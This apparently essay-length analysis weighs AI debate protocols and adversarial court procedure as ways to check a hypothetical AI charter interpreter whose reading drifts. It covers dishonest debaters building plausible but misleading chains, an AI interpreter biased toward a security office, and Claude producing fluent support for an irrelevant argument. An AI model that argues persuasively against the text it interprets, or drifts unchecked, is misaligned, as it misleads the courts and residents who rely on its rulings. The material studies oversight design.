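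Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, use this idea to design a simpler protocol. Bob can either choose a part of Alice's argument to examine or show that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. If he shows this, Alice loses immediately. Honesty is then each side's best strategy on every question, whatever the other side does. They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better without further assumptions about how human judgments work.

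The argument the security office would make at ruling 147 lacks the stability that Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect of legal arguments. They expect stability because courts weigh many uncertain pieces of evidence. That may be true of some legal arguments, but ruling 147 relies on ruling 146, which relies on ruling 145, and so on back to the charter. One bad link breaks the whole chain, and a random check has only a one-in-146 chance of finding it. Under Li and colleagues' rules, the resident's advocate could win by showing that the chain is too sensitive. An argument that rests entirely on the word "only" would survive, because it has just one point to check.

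A court with a founding charter might want such a rule for this reason alone. The rule would sometimes defeat a sound reading that rested on a long chain of rulings, but the office could then argue for that reading directly from the charter.

However, the chain may not contain a bad ruling. If each ruling widened the test only slightly, advocates who narrowed their dispute to a single step would give the judge nothing to object to. Irving and colleagues noticed a similar problem with simulations that involve chance. A dishonest debater could choose the random events so that every step looks plausible but the final outcome is extremely improbable. They don't have a general solution, but they suggest that an honest debater could sometimes point to a measurement that changes implausibly over the whole simulation. The resident's advocate could do the same by comparing how many residents' records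 the clause protected at ruling 1 with how many it protects now.

### A judge who gets the small questions wrong

All these protocols assume that the judge will correctly answer the small question left at the end of the debate. That assumption is reasonable when the question is whether 15 is prime, but in the records case, the last question might be whether a bakery's bank records are "relevant" to a fraud inquiry about one of its customers. An AI interpreter whose understanding of "relevant" has drifted will get this question wrong, however well the advocates narrow the dispute. It would be safer to give the last question to people, or to an AI system that has read the charter but none of the rulings.

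The judge's mistakes can also spread to the advocates. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) shows that when debaters have to learn the right answers from a judge's verdicts, a few wrong verdicts can cause several times as many mistakes by the debaters. AI advocates therefore shouldn't be trained to win before the interpreter they are supposed to check. The paper also gives an example in which two competing debaters may be wrong half the time, while two cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. So competition isn't always the best way to train debaters, though this doesn't show that cooperating advocates would be better in a hearing.

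Some calculations may not need an opposing AI to check them. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) describes how a single AI system can prove that it has done a calculation correctly, if a few wrong answers wouldn't change the result. But the person checking the proof needs a description of the calculation, and nobody has such a description for interpreting a charter.

### If it can write the brief, can it judge the case?

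Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, argues that an AI system that can write better briefs than human lawyers is almost an AI judge. The system would write the most persuasive argument it could for each possible result, then choose the result with the best argument. It would only need to add a way to compare two opinions.

To test the system, Volokh would have a panel of experts compare its opinions with those of, say, ten average judges, without knowing which were which. If the system did at least as well as the average judge, he thinks courts should in principle accept it, however it reached its conclusions, provided they could protect it from hackers. It would also be cheaper and quicker, which would help people who can't easily afford to go to court. He proposes a different test for questions of fact.

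Volokh points out that if an argument persuades the panel, the panel has concluded that the result is correct. So although it may seem strange to choose persuasiveness over correctness, it is hard to think of a more practical test for an ordinary court.

The objection is that an opinion can be persuasive without being faithful to the text. A panel would probably find ruling 147 well reasoned, as the reviewer did. The broad reading would also be easier to defend, because its author could cite 146 earlier rulings. Comparing the system with an average judge is also a problem, because human judges misread different clauses and other judges can disagree with them. An AI interpreter that misreads the records clause may misread it in every case.

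Volokh's AI judge considers both sides, since it writes an argument for each result. But the same system writes all the arguments and picks the winner, and nobody challenges its choice before the panel votes. His test would be harder to pass if the panel also heard from an AI opponent whose only task was to show where the opinion departed from the text.

### An AI advocate in a Supreme Court case

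In *Automating oral argument*, Unikowsky tested an AI advocate on Williams v. Reed, a case he had argued before the US Supreme Court. He gave the briefs, the key precedents and some tips to Claude 4 Opus, a 2025 model from Anthropic. Then he asked it the questions the justices had asked him, leaving out a couple that no longer made sense. He had an AI voice read the answers and spliced them into the court's recording.

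Unikowsky thought the result was outstanding and concluded that an AI system would be an above-average Supreme Court advocate. Claude's command of the record was thorough, and it never stumbled and made several arguments that hadn't occurred to him, though it sometimes missed the point of a question. This was only one case, he alone evaluated the performance, and the justices couldn't ask follow-up questions about Claude's answers. But Claude needed no time to prepare, and newer models would presumably do better.

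Unikowsky wants courts to allow AI advocates, partly because they could make the two sides more equal. If one side's lawyer rates 7 out of 10 and the other's rates 4, AI might raise both to 8. The better argument would then be more likely to win.

Unikowsky also asked Claude for three ways the Twenty-First Amendment, which ended Prohibition, supported his side. The amendment has nothing to do with the case, and Claude was reluctant to answer. When he insisted, it wrote three fluent paragraphs about the division of power between the states and the federal government. He doubts that he could have done better in six hours, and he takes the answer as evidence of how quickly AI can think.

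That answer shows a risk in letting AI advocates interpret a founding text. An advocate who can find support for a civil-rights claim in a clause about alcohol could probably find support in a city charter for keeping every resident's bank records. Claude's reluctance would have been more useful to a court than the three paragraphs it wrote. A court could require AI advocates to report such doubts, for example by rating how relevant they think each cited passage is.

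One of Unikowsky's readers asked why judges shouldn't question a chatbot themselves. An AI interpreter could do that, but it would be limited to the questions it generated.

### Simulated courts

*Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes SimCourt, a simulation of an entire court that follows the five stages of a Chinese criminal trial. AI agents play the judge, prosecutor, defense lawyer, defendant and stenographer, and all except the stenographer have a strategy. The lawyers plan how to attack the other side's case and defend their own, while the judge plans what to investigate. The agents can look up more than 55,000 Chinese laws and search for similar cases, and they revise their plans after each stage.

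This design would need changes before an AI interpreter could use it. Before it hears anyone, the judge makes its first plan from the indictment, the evidence and similar past cases, so it may start with the kind of early theory that worried Fuller. Zhang and colleagues also score its judgments partly by how closely they match those of real courts, but an AI interpreter with the final say would have no such benchmark.

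*LLM Agents in Law* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys several other designs. In AgentCourt, lawyer agents build knowledge by arguing against each other. AgentsCourt combines a debate with legal research to help an AI judge decide, and SAMVAD models how judges in India deliberate. LegalSim may be the most useful for someone designing a new court, because it searches for harmful strategies that obey the rules of procedure. A city could run something like it before adopting rules for its court, to see how a security office might exploit them.

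### A lawyer for every reading

Above all, AI advocates would make opposition cheaper. In the example based on Dewatripont and Tirole's model, a resident who valued the deletion of the records at 3 wouldn't pay for an advocate who needed a prize of 4. If AI made the search a hundred times cheaper, a prize of 0.04 would be enough. Or suppose a brief costs $3,000 from a human lawyer and $5 from an AI system. Two advocates in each of 10,000 rulings a year would cost $60 million with human lawyers and $100,000 with AI. These prices are invented, but the real gap could be very large.

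At such prices, a court could appoint advocates for ruling 147 as readily as for the first, so it wouldn't have to guess which cases were routine. It could also appoint more than two. One might argue that the clause covers only the suspect's own records, another that it extends to people who did business with the suspect, and a third that it includes everyone who used the same bank branch. A fourth could argue from the charter alone, without reading any of the rulings.

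The court could also repeat hearings. Irving and colleagues suggest holding two debates on the same question and switching who speaks first, in case the order gives one side an advantage. If a fresh copy of the interpreter reached a different result when the order changed, the court would know the ruling depended on more than the arguments.

Irving and colleagues want the debaters to be equally strong, which is easiest to achieve with two copies of the same model. But if the advocates were also copies of the interpreter, they would probably share its misunderstandings. A court could instead use two copies of one model as advocates and another company's model as the interpreter. The two models might still share some mistakes, because they would have learned from much of the same text.

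Two briefs in every case would come to 20,000 a year, far more than human reviewers could read with any care. But the court could require the advocates to end each hearing with one paragraph stating the point on which they still disagree. The reviewers would then have about 40 paragraphs to read each working day.

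## Does hearing both sides correct a judge's first reading?

Fuller thought opposing advocates stop a judge from settling too early on a familiar answer. If he was right, a judge who already leans one way should change their mind more often after hearing two advocates than after hearing the same material from one person. Researchers began testing this on students in the early 1970s, and others have recently run similar experiments with AI advocates and AI judges.

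### A tavern fight, described by one person or two

In 1972 John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind asked college students to judge a man who had used force after someone attacked him in a tavern. *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (Damaška, 1975) describes the design. Fifty short statements gave the facts, half suggesting that the man had lawfully defended himself and half that he had gone too far. The students had to decide whether he had used more force than he thought necessary, or more than a reasonable person would have thought necessary.

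The researchers first led half of the students to expect that the defendant was guilty. According to Diamond and Zeisel's *Book Review* (1977) of Thibaut and Walker's work, the researchers did this by reading them a series of cases in which the same kind of act had mostly been unlawful. Then some students heard a "prosecutor" read the 25 damaging statements and a "defense" lawyer read the 25 favorable ones. The others heard one person read all 50, still sorted into the two groups.

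Among students who had not been given an expectation, the number of presenters made no statistically significant difference. Students led to expect guilt were significantly more likely to find the man guilty when one person read everything. This difference was largest partway through, when they had heard only the damaging statements.

That last detail is a problem for Fuller's explanation. The defense hadn't spoken yet, so its account couldn't have kept the students' minds open. Diamond and Zeisel suggest that the students discounted what an obviously partisan speaker said and were less critical of a presenter who seemed balanced. If so, an interpreter that already favors the security office might be safer reading the office's own brief than a neutral-looking summary of it.

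### Searching harder on the weaker side

In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) studied lawyers instead of judges, using 104 first-year law students to play the lawyers in a very similar case. The students bought facts with points that they believed would affect their pay, and each new fact took more points than the last. Half of them worked for a client and expected to earn more if the client won. The researchers told the other half to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. They also set the share of favorable facts each student found at 25%, 50% or 75%.

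Partisans searched harder than the court's helpers only when the evidence was going against them. When 25% of the facts favored their side, partisans bought 26 facts on average, while the court's helpers bought about 20. When 50% or 75% of the facts favored their side, the difference was not significant.

The partisans told the judge almost nothing that hurt their own side. When two of them opposed each other in a case where the facts split 25–75, the judge saw a split of about 36–64. Two lawyers working for the court passed on roughly the 25–75 split they had found.

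Most of this distortion came from the lawyers' unequal effort. When both lawyers were partisan, the one on the weaker side bought 27.5 facts, about 7 of them helpful, and the one on the stronger side bought 17, about 13 of them helpful. A judge shown only the 20 helpful facts would see a split of 35–65. If both lawyers had bought the same number of facts, the judge would have seen 25–75 even if each lawyer had hidden every unhelpful one.

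The extra search helps the judge if the evidence that turned up first was unrepresentative. If that evidence was representative, the search makes the stronger side's case look weaker than it is, as Lind and colleagues acknowledge. In the records case, the most obvious material at ruling 147 is the same interpreter's 146 earlier rulings, which are a poor sample of the evidence about what the charter means. An advocate who responded to those rulings by searching harder would be useful, but would also make a reading that the charter plainly supports look doubtful.

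In the same experiment, when one partisan faced one lawyer working for the court, an evenly balanced case reached the judge as about 60–40 in the partisan's favor. A security office with its own lawyers would have this advantage over a public advocate who reported both sides fairly.

Diamond and Zeisel doubt that real lawyers would behave like the students, who had only one case each. A busy lawyer who finds bad evidence early might give up and work on a case they could win. This is less of a worry with AI advocates, because a court could run a separate copy for each case and give it a fixed budget for searching.

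### Damaška's objections

Damaška, a law professor who knew both systems, thought the 1972 experiment provided no evidence about which procedure finds the truth. The researchers had no independent way to tell whether the man's use of force was lawful, so the students who followed their expectation of guilt, rather than those who resisted it, may have been right.

He also thought the "inquisitorial" version left out the main feature of inquisitorial courts, questioning by the judge. In both versions the students listened to facts that someone had already sorted into two groups. Continental courts also hear opposing arguments after the evidence has been presented, so the comparison didn't match the real difference between the systems. Diamond and Zeisel make a similar complaint, calling some of the inquisitorial versions in this research "only parodies of the real world".

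Damaška was also concerned that the evidence was evenly balanced, with 25 statements on each side, so a small influence could decide the case. He suspected that the effect might disappear if the students had to be sure beyond reasonable doubt. He accepted the narrower conclusion that in close cases, two-sided summaries of established facts counteract an expectation of guilt better than a one-sided summary does.

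Damaška's most basic objection was that the students weren't weighing evidence. They took every statement as true and decided whether the conduct met a legal standard, which he compared to hearing closing arguments. This makes the experiment more relevant to interpreting a founding text, because an interpreter that decides whether an undisputed bank record is "relevant" is doing much the same thing. But the objection about truth still applies, and Damaška thought a legal assessment was "true" in a different sense, that of being correct or coherent within a body of law.

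He proposed a better experiment for questions of fact. Researchers would film a staged crime, such as a drunk driver killing someone, and list everything a viewer could observe. Witnesses would watch the film and testify at mock trials. The judge would question them in some trials, and lawyers would in others. Some judges would start with a bias. The researchers could compare each judge's findings with the list.

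Thibaut and Walker repeated experiments in France, Germany and England. In one that Diamond and Zeisel describe, students from those countries and the United States preferred the adversarial procedure. This is evidence that people find the procedure fair, but it doesn't show whether it corrects a judge's first reading.

### People who read AI debates

Recent experiments deal with Damaška's complaint about truth by using questions with known answers. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. They first asked each participant about the general topic, such as whether anyone has built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. They arranged for roughly half the participants to start with the right general belief and half with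 the wrong one.

Participants then chose between two specific statements. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. Participants then read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, and chose again. In the consultancy version, participants could question a single copy that argued for one statement, which was the wrong one about half the time.

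The study collected 507 human judgments under five conditions. The main result is that accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again. Of these, 19 switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and 4 switched the other way. Among the 80 people in the consultancy condition, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be chance. Yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, more than it did after debate.

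Most of the improvement came from the 45 people who started with the wrong general belief. Their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, but with so few people this wasn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Even if the effect is real, their accuracy after hearing both sides was still below the 50% expected from guessing.

Another 89 people read a debate about one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. They scored 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered beforehand. Carro and colleagues think this suggests that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the plausible range for the 58.4% score is 49% to 67%, so it may not carry over at all. Carryover would matter to a court because correcting ruling 147 achieves little if the interpreter returns to the broad reading in ruling 148.

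Combining people's answers improved accuracy more than having them discuss the debate. When the researchers grouped participants in threes and took a majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. In a separate condition, participants discussed the debate for up to ten minutes, and their accuracy barely changed.

### AI judges with a first answer

Carro and colleagues also tested eight AI models as judges: GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, and three small open models. Stronger models are now in use. The table shows results for six of the eight when the researchers simply asked for an answer before and after the debate.

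| AI judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No (p = .068) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

These judges mostly knew the answers already, so debate had little to correct. The researchers therefore gave some copies of the judges a wrong general belief in their instructions. Among these copies, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% after debate, which still left it wrong about four times out of five. GPT-5.2, which had gained from debate without the wrong belief, fell from 16.7% to 5.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1% to 8.1%.

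The model was instructed to answer from the assigned perspective, but also to change its answer if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. A model that kept the wrong belief may just have been following instructions, so this result doesn't show that AI systems resist correction.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information, and helps less when the judge has to revise an existing belief. If so, debate would help less in a court whose AI interpreter has already read the charter, the drafting notes and all 146 rulings, because the advocates could tell it very little new.

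Adding more copies of the same judge didn't help either. When panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In similar panels without that requirement, when only one judge had the right answer, that judge gave it up 25.8% of the time. When only one judge had the wrong answer, that judge corrected it 17.7% of the time. Discussion improved accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven that mixed models from different companies. Those judges also had different invented personalities, so the mix of models may not explain the improvement.

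### Protecting right answers and correcting wrong ones

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied a subject on which people had stronger opinions. They asked 68 Americans to judge specific scientific claims about COVID-19. Half of the participants had mainstream views about COVID-19 and half had skeptical ones. In one version, two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim, and in the other, a single copy argued for an assigned answer. Participants could ask questions in both versions.

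Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancy sessions. Debate's advantage was about 15 percentage points for people with mainstream views, but for skeptics it was under 5 points and could have been due to chance.

Much of debate's advantage came from people keeping answers that were already right. Participants with mainstream views went from right to wrong in 22.9% of consultancy sessions but only 8.6% of debates. Debate showed no such advantage in the result closest to premature closure. Among participants who were confident in a wrong answer, 33.3% corrected themselves after a debate and 41.9% after a consultancy session, a difference that could be due to chance.

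This makes sense because a consultant who happens to be right can argue against the mistake unopposed. When a consultant correctly disagreed with a participant's first answer, the participant ended up right 75% of the time. But when a consultant wrongly disagreed, about half of the participants abandoned a correct answer. A court needs a hearing because it doesn't know which kind of adviser it has.

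Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-4o judges with human-like personas were 78.5% accurate after debate, more accurate than the human judges. But this is a final score, so it doesn't show how often those judges gave up a wrong first answer.

The risk that debate will mislead a judge matters most when the judge is usually right. In Carro and colleagues' main experiment, debate corrected 35% of the people who started out wrong and misled 11% of those who started out right. Suppose an interpreter reads its charter correctly in 90 out of 100 disputes, and debate changes its answers at the same rates. Debate would correct 3 or 4 of the interpreter's 10 errors and introduce 9 or 10 new ones. At these rates, debate improves accuracy only if the judge starts out wrong in more than about 23% of disputes. The figures for Rahman and colleagues' mainstream participants give almost the same threshold.

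That threshold is rough, since the 11% comes from only four people, and GPT-5.2 gained from debate despite starting at about 85%. But it suggests a court shouldn't assume that hearing advocates on every question is harmless. The records clause is a better candidate for advocacy than most, because by ruling 147 the interpreter gets nearly every dispute about the word "relevant" wrong, so advocates could turn few right answers into wrong ones.

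### From a fact to a reading

In the debate about supersonic flight, one advocate could point out that Concorde, a supersonic airliner, started carrying passengers in 1976. A reader who learns this can hardly still believe that nobody ever built such an aircraft. The advocate for the narrow reading of "relevant" has no fact that decisive. Even the best drafting note needs interpreting, and an interpreter that favors the broad reading will probably find a way to read the note as consistent with it.

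The beliefs in these experiments were also easy to give up. The tavern students had held theirs for a few minutes, and most of Carro and colleagues' participants had probably never thought about their topics. Rahman and colleagues' participants had stronger views on COVID-19, but they hadn't published 146 decisions based on them. An interpreter that abandoned the broad reading would have to distinguish many of its earlier rulings or admit they were wrong. An AI system might not find that embarrassing, as a human judge might, but unless the court withholds those rulings, it still has them in front of it as reasons to keep the broad reading.

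### How to test an AI interpreter

Damaška's film has a possible equivalent for texts. The drafters of an invented charter could decide in advance how its records clause applies to 200 disputes and seal their answers. An AI interpreter would then rule on the first 146 after reading only the security office's briefs. Some copies of the interpreter would presumably start to read the clause broadly on their own, so the researchers wouldn't have to instruct them to believe something false.

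At ruling 147, copies that had drifted would go through different hearings:

- **No new argument.** The interpreter simply reconsiders the clause.
- **An instruction to argue against itself.** Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, thought that several biases arise because people don't consider possibilities at odds with what they currently believe, so they tested ways of getting people to do so. An instruction like this costs almost nothing.
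- **Both arguments in one neutral memo.** This is the single presenter from the tavern experiment.
- **The same arguments from two advocates.** Any difference from the memo would come from the contest itself.
- **Two advocates who can search and reply.** This would add whatever the advocates find for themselves.

Copies that still held the correct reading would go through the same hearings, to show how often each hearing changes a correct reading to a wrong one. Another charter, for which the drafters had chosen the broad reading, would show whether an interpreter had merely learned to prefer narrow readings.

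The test would have to vary the order of speakers, because whoever spoke last in the tavern experiment had more influence. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), an earlier paper by Carro and others, found the same bias toward the second speaker when AI debaters took turns. It also found that AI debaters were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed. If the advocate for the narrow reading were another copy of the interpreter, it would be arguing against its own view, so the test should include advocates built on other models.

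If telling the interpreter to argue against itself corrected as many rulings as two advocates did, the court could do without the advocates. If only the advocates made a difference, the researchers should continue without them to about ruling 160, to see whether the interpreter keeps the corrected reading or drifts back to its first one.

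## Who argues the reading that no party wants?

The debate experiments assigned two advocates opposite answers, so one of them always argued for the correct answer. American courts instead follow the principle of party presentation, under which the parties frame the issues and the court decides only those. If neither side argues for the correct reading of a text, the court may never consider it.

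### Three courts that went too far

In *Greenlaw v. United States* (2008), the defendant appealed because he thought his prison sentence was too long. The government didn't appeal. The appeals court decided that the sentence was too short and added 15 years, for a total of 622 months. The Supreme Court held that the appeals court couldn't do this on its own initiative, partly because defendants would otherwise appeal without fair warning that they risked a longer sentence.

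*United States v. Sineneng-Smith* (2020) concerned a California immigration consultant who charged clients about $6,800 each for applications that she knew had missed a legal deadline. A jury convicted her of encouraging people to stay in the country illegally. She argued on appeal that the law didn't cover her conduct and that the First Amendment protected it. The appeals judges asked three outside organizations to argue a different question, whether the law restricted too much of other people's speech. They gave the organizations 20 minutes at the new hearing and her lawyer 10, and then struck the law down. The Supreme Court unanimously sent the case back, calling this a "takeover of the appeal".

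The Supreme Court applied the principle again in *Clark v. Sweeney* (November 2025). A juror in Jeremiah Sweeney's murder trial had visited the crime scene on his own and told the other jurors about it. Sweeney later claimed that his lawyer should have had the other jurors questioned. A federal appeals court ordered a new trial for a different reason, a combination of failures by the juror, the judge and the lawyer. The Supreme Court reversed because Sweeney had never argued this himself and the state had never had a chance to answer it. It said that courts should rule on the arguments the parties make and not add their own.

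Judges give three main reasons for the principle. The first is fair notice, but Miller (2023) points out in *Judge Silberman, Party Presentation, and the Non-Court Court* that a court can usually provide it by asking for more briefs. Miller, a federal appeals judge, puts more weight on neutrality, because a court that makes arguments for the parties may favor the one it sympathizes with. The third is accuracy. Parties know their own cases and have something to lose, so they should find better arguments than a judge would.

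The accuracy argument depends on both sides having competent lawyers. In *Party presentation*, Little objects that trial judges see unequal lawyers every day, and that courts have long intervened to prevent miscarriages of justice. He still thinks the appeals court in Sweeney's case should have asked the state to respond before ordering a new trial.

The principle is also more flexible than these cases suggest. The Supreme Court called it "supple, not ironclad" in Sineneng-Smith. As Miller notes, the government's brief in that case barely mentioned party presentation, so the justices enforced the principle on a ground that neither party had really argued. In a 1991 decision quoted in Punch and Jurists' *Kamen v. Kemper Financial Services, Inc*, the Court said that once an issue is properly before a court, the court isn't limited to the parties' legal theories.

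### Two sides that share a mistake

All three reasons are strongest when the parties disagree about whatever matters. In the records case, suppose the security office and the city's tax office both want the files of everyone who used a certain bank branch, and they ask the AI interpreter to decide which office may keep them. Each argues that the files are relevant to its own inquiry. Even skilled lawyers could argue at length without either side suggesting that the charter forbids both offices from keeping the files.

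Sometimes a party sees the argument and chooses not to make it. Miller describes a case in which insurance agents challenged a rule that let national banks with a branch in a small town sell insurance nationwide. The agents said that the underlying statute, section 92, allowed only local sales. They expressly declined to argue that section 92 no longer existed, even though Congress had apparently left it out by accident when it reenacted the banking law in 1918. Miller thinks they probably wanted a narrow victory that the Supreme Court would be less likely to review.

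The appeals court in Washington raised the question anyway and decided that section 92 had been repealed. Judge Laurence Silberman dissented. He admitted it might seem odd to apply a statute that might not exist, but he thought almost every lawsuit rests on legal assumptions that nobody contests. A court that felt free to examine them all, he argued, would be deciding its own dispute instead of the parties'. In 1993 the Supreme Court held that section 92 was still in force, but that the appeals court had been entitled to raise the question.

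Both camps can cite this case. The judges looked for a mistake that the parties had ignored and made one themselves. But because they raised the question, banks and insurance agents across the country eventually learned whether the statute was in force.

### Frost's argument and the reply

Frost (2009), in *The Limits of Advocacy*, defends judges who raise new issues. Federal courts settle disputes and also make statements of law that bind everyone who comes later. If the parties leave out a relevant argument, by mistake or on purpose, the court may issue a statement of law that is wrong or incomplete. Frost therefore thinks judges have to raise the missing argument themselves. They should avoid becoming advocates and let the parties debate the new question before ruling on it. She adds that judges can use this power to rule more narrowly, by refusing to adopt a broad proposition that the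 parties rely on.

The Supreme Court has often done what Frost recommends, sometimes with less care. In Mapp v. Ohio (1961), it overruled one of its own precedents and required state courts to exclude evidence that the police had obtained illegally. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Perttu v. Richards*, Mapp's lawyer had expressly disavowed any request to overrule that precedent. Only an outside brief had asked for it, in one three-sentence paragraph. In Perttu itself, a 2025 case about prisoners' lawsuits, five justices relied on an argument from a group of law professors, while four objected that no party had made it.

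Anderson (2022), in *The Principle of Party Presentation*, takes the stricter view. He thinks a judge who wants to raise an issue should first work out whether the law requires, forbids or permits doing so. If the law only permits it, the judge should explain which interests of the courts outweigh the parties' interest in controlling their own case. It isn't enough for the judge to think they have a better theory. Silberman went further and denied that courts owe Congress any abstract duty to enforce or not enforce its laws outside the disputes people bring.

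Frost seems to have the better argument when the text is a charter, because a charter's meaning also affects residents who aren't at the hearing. Miller's worry about neutrality still applies, as it does to iura novit curia, and the problem may be worse with an AI interpreter. If the AI has drifted toward the office's reading, it will probably notice more of the overlooked arguments that help the office.

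### Who are the "regular forces"?

On October 4, 2025, President Trump called 300 members of the Illinois National Guard into federal service to protect immigration officers and federal buildings around Chicago. He relied on a statute that lets a president do this when he is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws". Illinois and Chicago sued.

In the trial court, both sides agreed that "regular forces" meant civilian federal officers, such as immigration agents. The judge held instead that the phrase meant the military. When the government challenged that reading on appeal, Illinois chose not to defend it, and the appeals court didn't decide the question. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the parties were mostly arguing about the word "unable" and whether judges could review the president's decision.

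Martin Lederman, a Georgetown law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, then filed the *Brief of Professor Martin S. Lederman as Amicus Curiae* (2025). He observed that the government had given the meaning of "regular forces" one footnote and that Illinois hadn't addressed it. He argued that the trial judge was right. A 1903 law had let the president call out the Guard when he couldn't execute the laws with "the other forces at his command". In 1908 Congress changed that phrase to "the regular forces", at a time when people commonly called soldiers in the standing army "Regulars". Lederman traced the new phrase back to 1776 military rules and knew of no official who had used it for civilian police. He also pointed out that a 1792 militia law had mentioned federal marshals by name, so Congress knew how to refer to civilian officers.

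The Supreme Court's *No. 25A443* (2025), the public log of filings in the case, shows that Lederman's brief arrived on October 21, the same day as the government's reply. Eight days later, the Court's *Order List* (2025) told both sides to address whether "regular forces" meant the military and how that would affect the statute. Each side had 12 days to file a brief of up to 15 pages, and another week to reply. Vladeck notes in *"Regular Forces" and the Insurrection Act* that the Court doesn't normally ask for extra briefs in emergency applications. The government defended the civilian reading, and Illinois now argued for the military one.

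On December 23, 2025, the Supreme Court majority in *Trump v. Illinois* concluded that the phrase probably means the military. It reasoned that a president can be "unable" to execute the laws with the military only where the military may lawfully execute them, and a different statute usually forbids the military from doing so. The government hadn't identified any authority allowing this in Illinois, so the Guard couldn't deploy.

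Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed about "regular forces" but would have stopped there, because the president hadn't yet determined that the military was unable to do the job. He would have asked for more briefs before deciding anything broader. He worried that in a future emergency, such as a mob outside a federal courthouse in Philadelphia, the majority's reasoning might prevent a president from calling out the Guard in time.

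Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, wrote in his *Trump v. Illinois* dissent that "injecting another issue into the matter was unwise". Illinois had given up the argument in the trial court, the appeals court and its first Supreme Court brief, so he considered it "waived or forfeited three times over". If the justices doubted the parties' reading, he wrote, they could have assumed for the sake of argument that it was right and decided the rest of the case. Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented separately and would also have decided only the arguments the parties had preserved.

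### What the two camps can take from the case

This case is a strong example for Frost's supporters. Two well-funded opponents with excellent lawyers had agreed on a reading that six justices thought was probably wrong, and none of the three dissenters argued that it was right. The statute also mattered to people outside the lawsuit because, as Vladeck explains, the president had used it for deployments in California and Oregon too. The Court did what Frost recommends by announcing the question and letting both sides answer.

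That also distinguishes the case from Clark v. Sweeney, in which the state had no chance to respond. But fair notice is only one reason for party presentation, and Alito's objection was mostly about the others. The Court's order showed Illinois which argument might win, and Illinois abandoned its earlier position to make it. This is the kind of selective help that Miller warns about. The justices also went beyond the parties' dispute to difficult questions about the use of troops, on which Alito thought they had received little briefing. Morrison & Foerster's *Party Presentation At The Supreme Court* adds that when a case is hurried, it is harder to decide whether to look beyond the parties' arguments. The parties are more likely to miss something important, but the court has less help in finding it.

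Neither camp has been consistent. Little recalls that Alito dissented in Greenlaw, arguing that appeals courts should have discretion to correct errors nobody had raised. No justice noted a dissent from Clark v. Sweeney, and a month later the majority decided the Illinois case on an argument it had invited.

Kavanaugh's position looks the most sensible to me. The Court had good evidence and two rounds of briefs on what "regular forces" means, but much less on what followed from that meaning. A similar rule would suit an AI interpreter. It could raise a reading that no party wants, but it could decide only the question it had announced.

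An AI interpreter would still need to think of the question. In the Illinois case, a trial judge had already rejected the parties' shared reading, and a specialist had then explained why in a long brief. An interpreter with no court below it would have only the specialist's brief, if someone filed one. The Illinois case attracted 13 outside briefs within five days because it had national attention, but a dispute about one bank branch would probably attract none.

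### Appointing someone to argue it

A court that suspects the parties have missed something can invite an amicus. In Greenlaw, the Supreme Court appointed the lawyer Jay Jorgensen to defend the longer sentence. In Dickerson v. United States (2000), it invited Paul Cassell, a law professor, to defend a statute on confessions that the Justice Department wouldn't defend. Devins and Prakash argue that federal courts may ask outsiders for legal advice only in this situation, when a party refuses to address a question the court thinks is relevant and the outsider supplies the opposing argument.

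This works well when the gap is obvious, as when nobody will defend a judgment. It is less reliable when both parties and the judge share an assumption, because then nobody knows that an argument is missing. By ruling 147, the AI interpreter treats the meaning of "relevant" as settled, so it has no reason to invite a challenge.

In France and the Netherlands, a senior public prosecutor at the highest court can appeal a judgment "in the interest of the law" after the parties have accepted it, even if the judge had no doubts. The court then decides whether the judgment was legally correct, but the parties normally keep the original result.

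A Dutch case shows why this can be useful. In 2019 a court in The Hague cleared a doctor who had ended the life of a woman with advanced dementia. The doctor had relied on a request the woman wrote while she could still decide for herself. Neither the doctor nor the trial prosecutors appealed, so the question would have stayed unsettled for other doctors. The Procurator General, who heads the prosecutor's office at the Dutch Supreme Court, took the case there in the interest of the law, a type of appeal that carried no risk of conviction for the doctor. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that doctors may sometimes follow such a request even if the patient can no longer confirm it.

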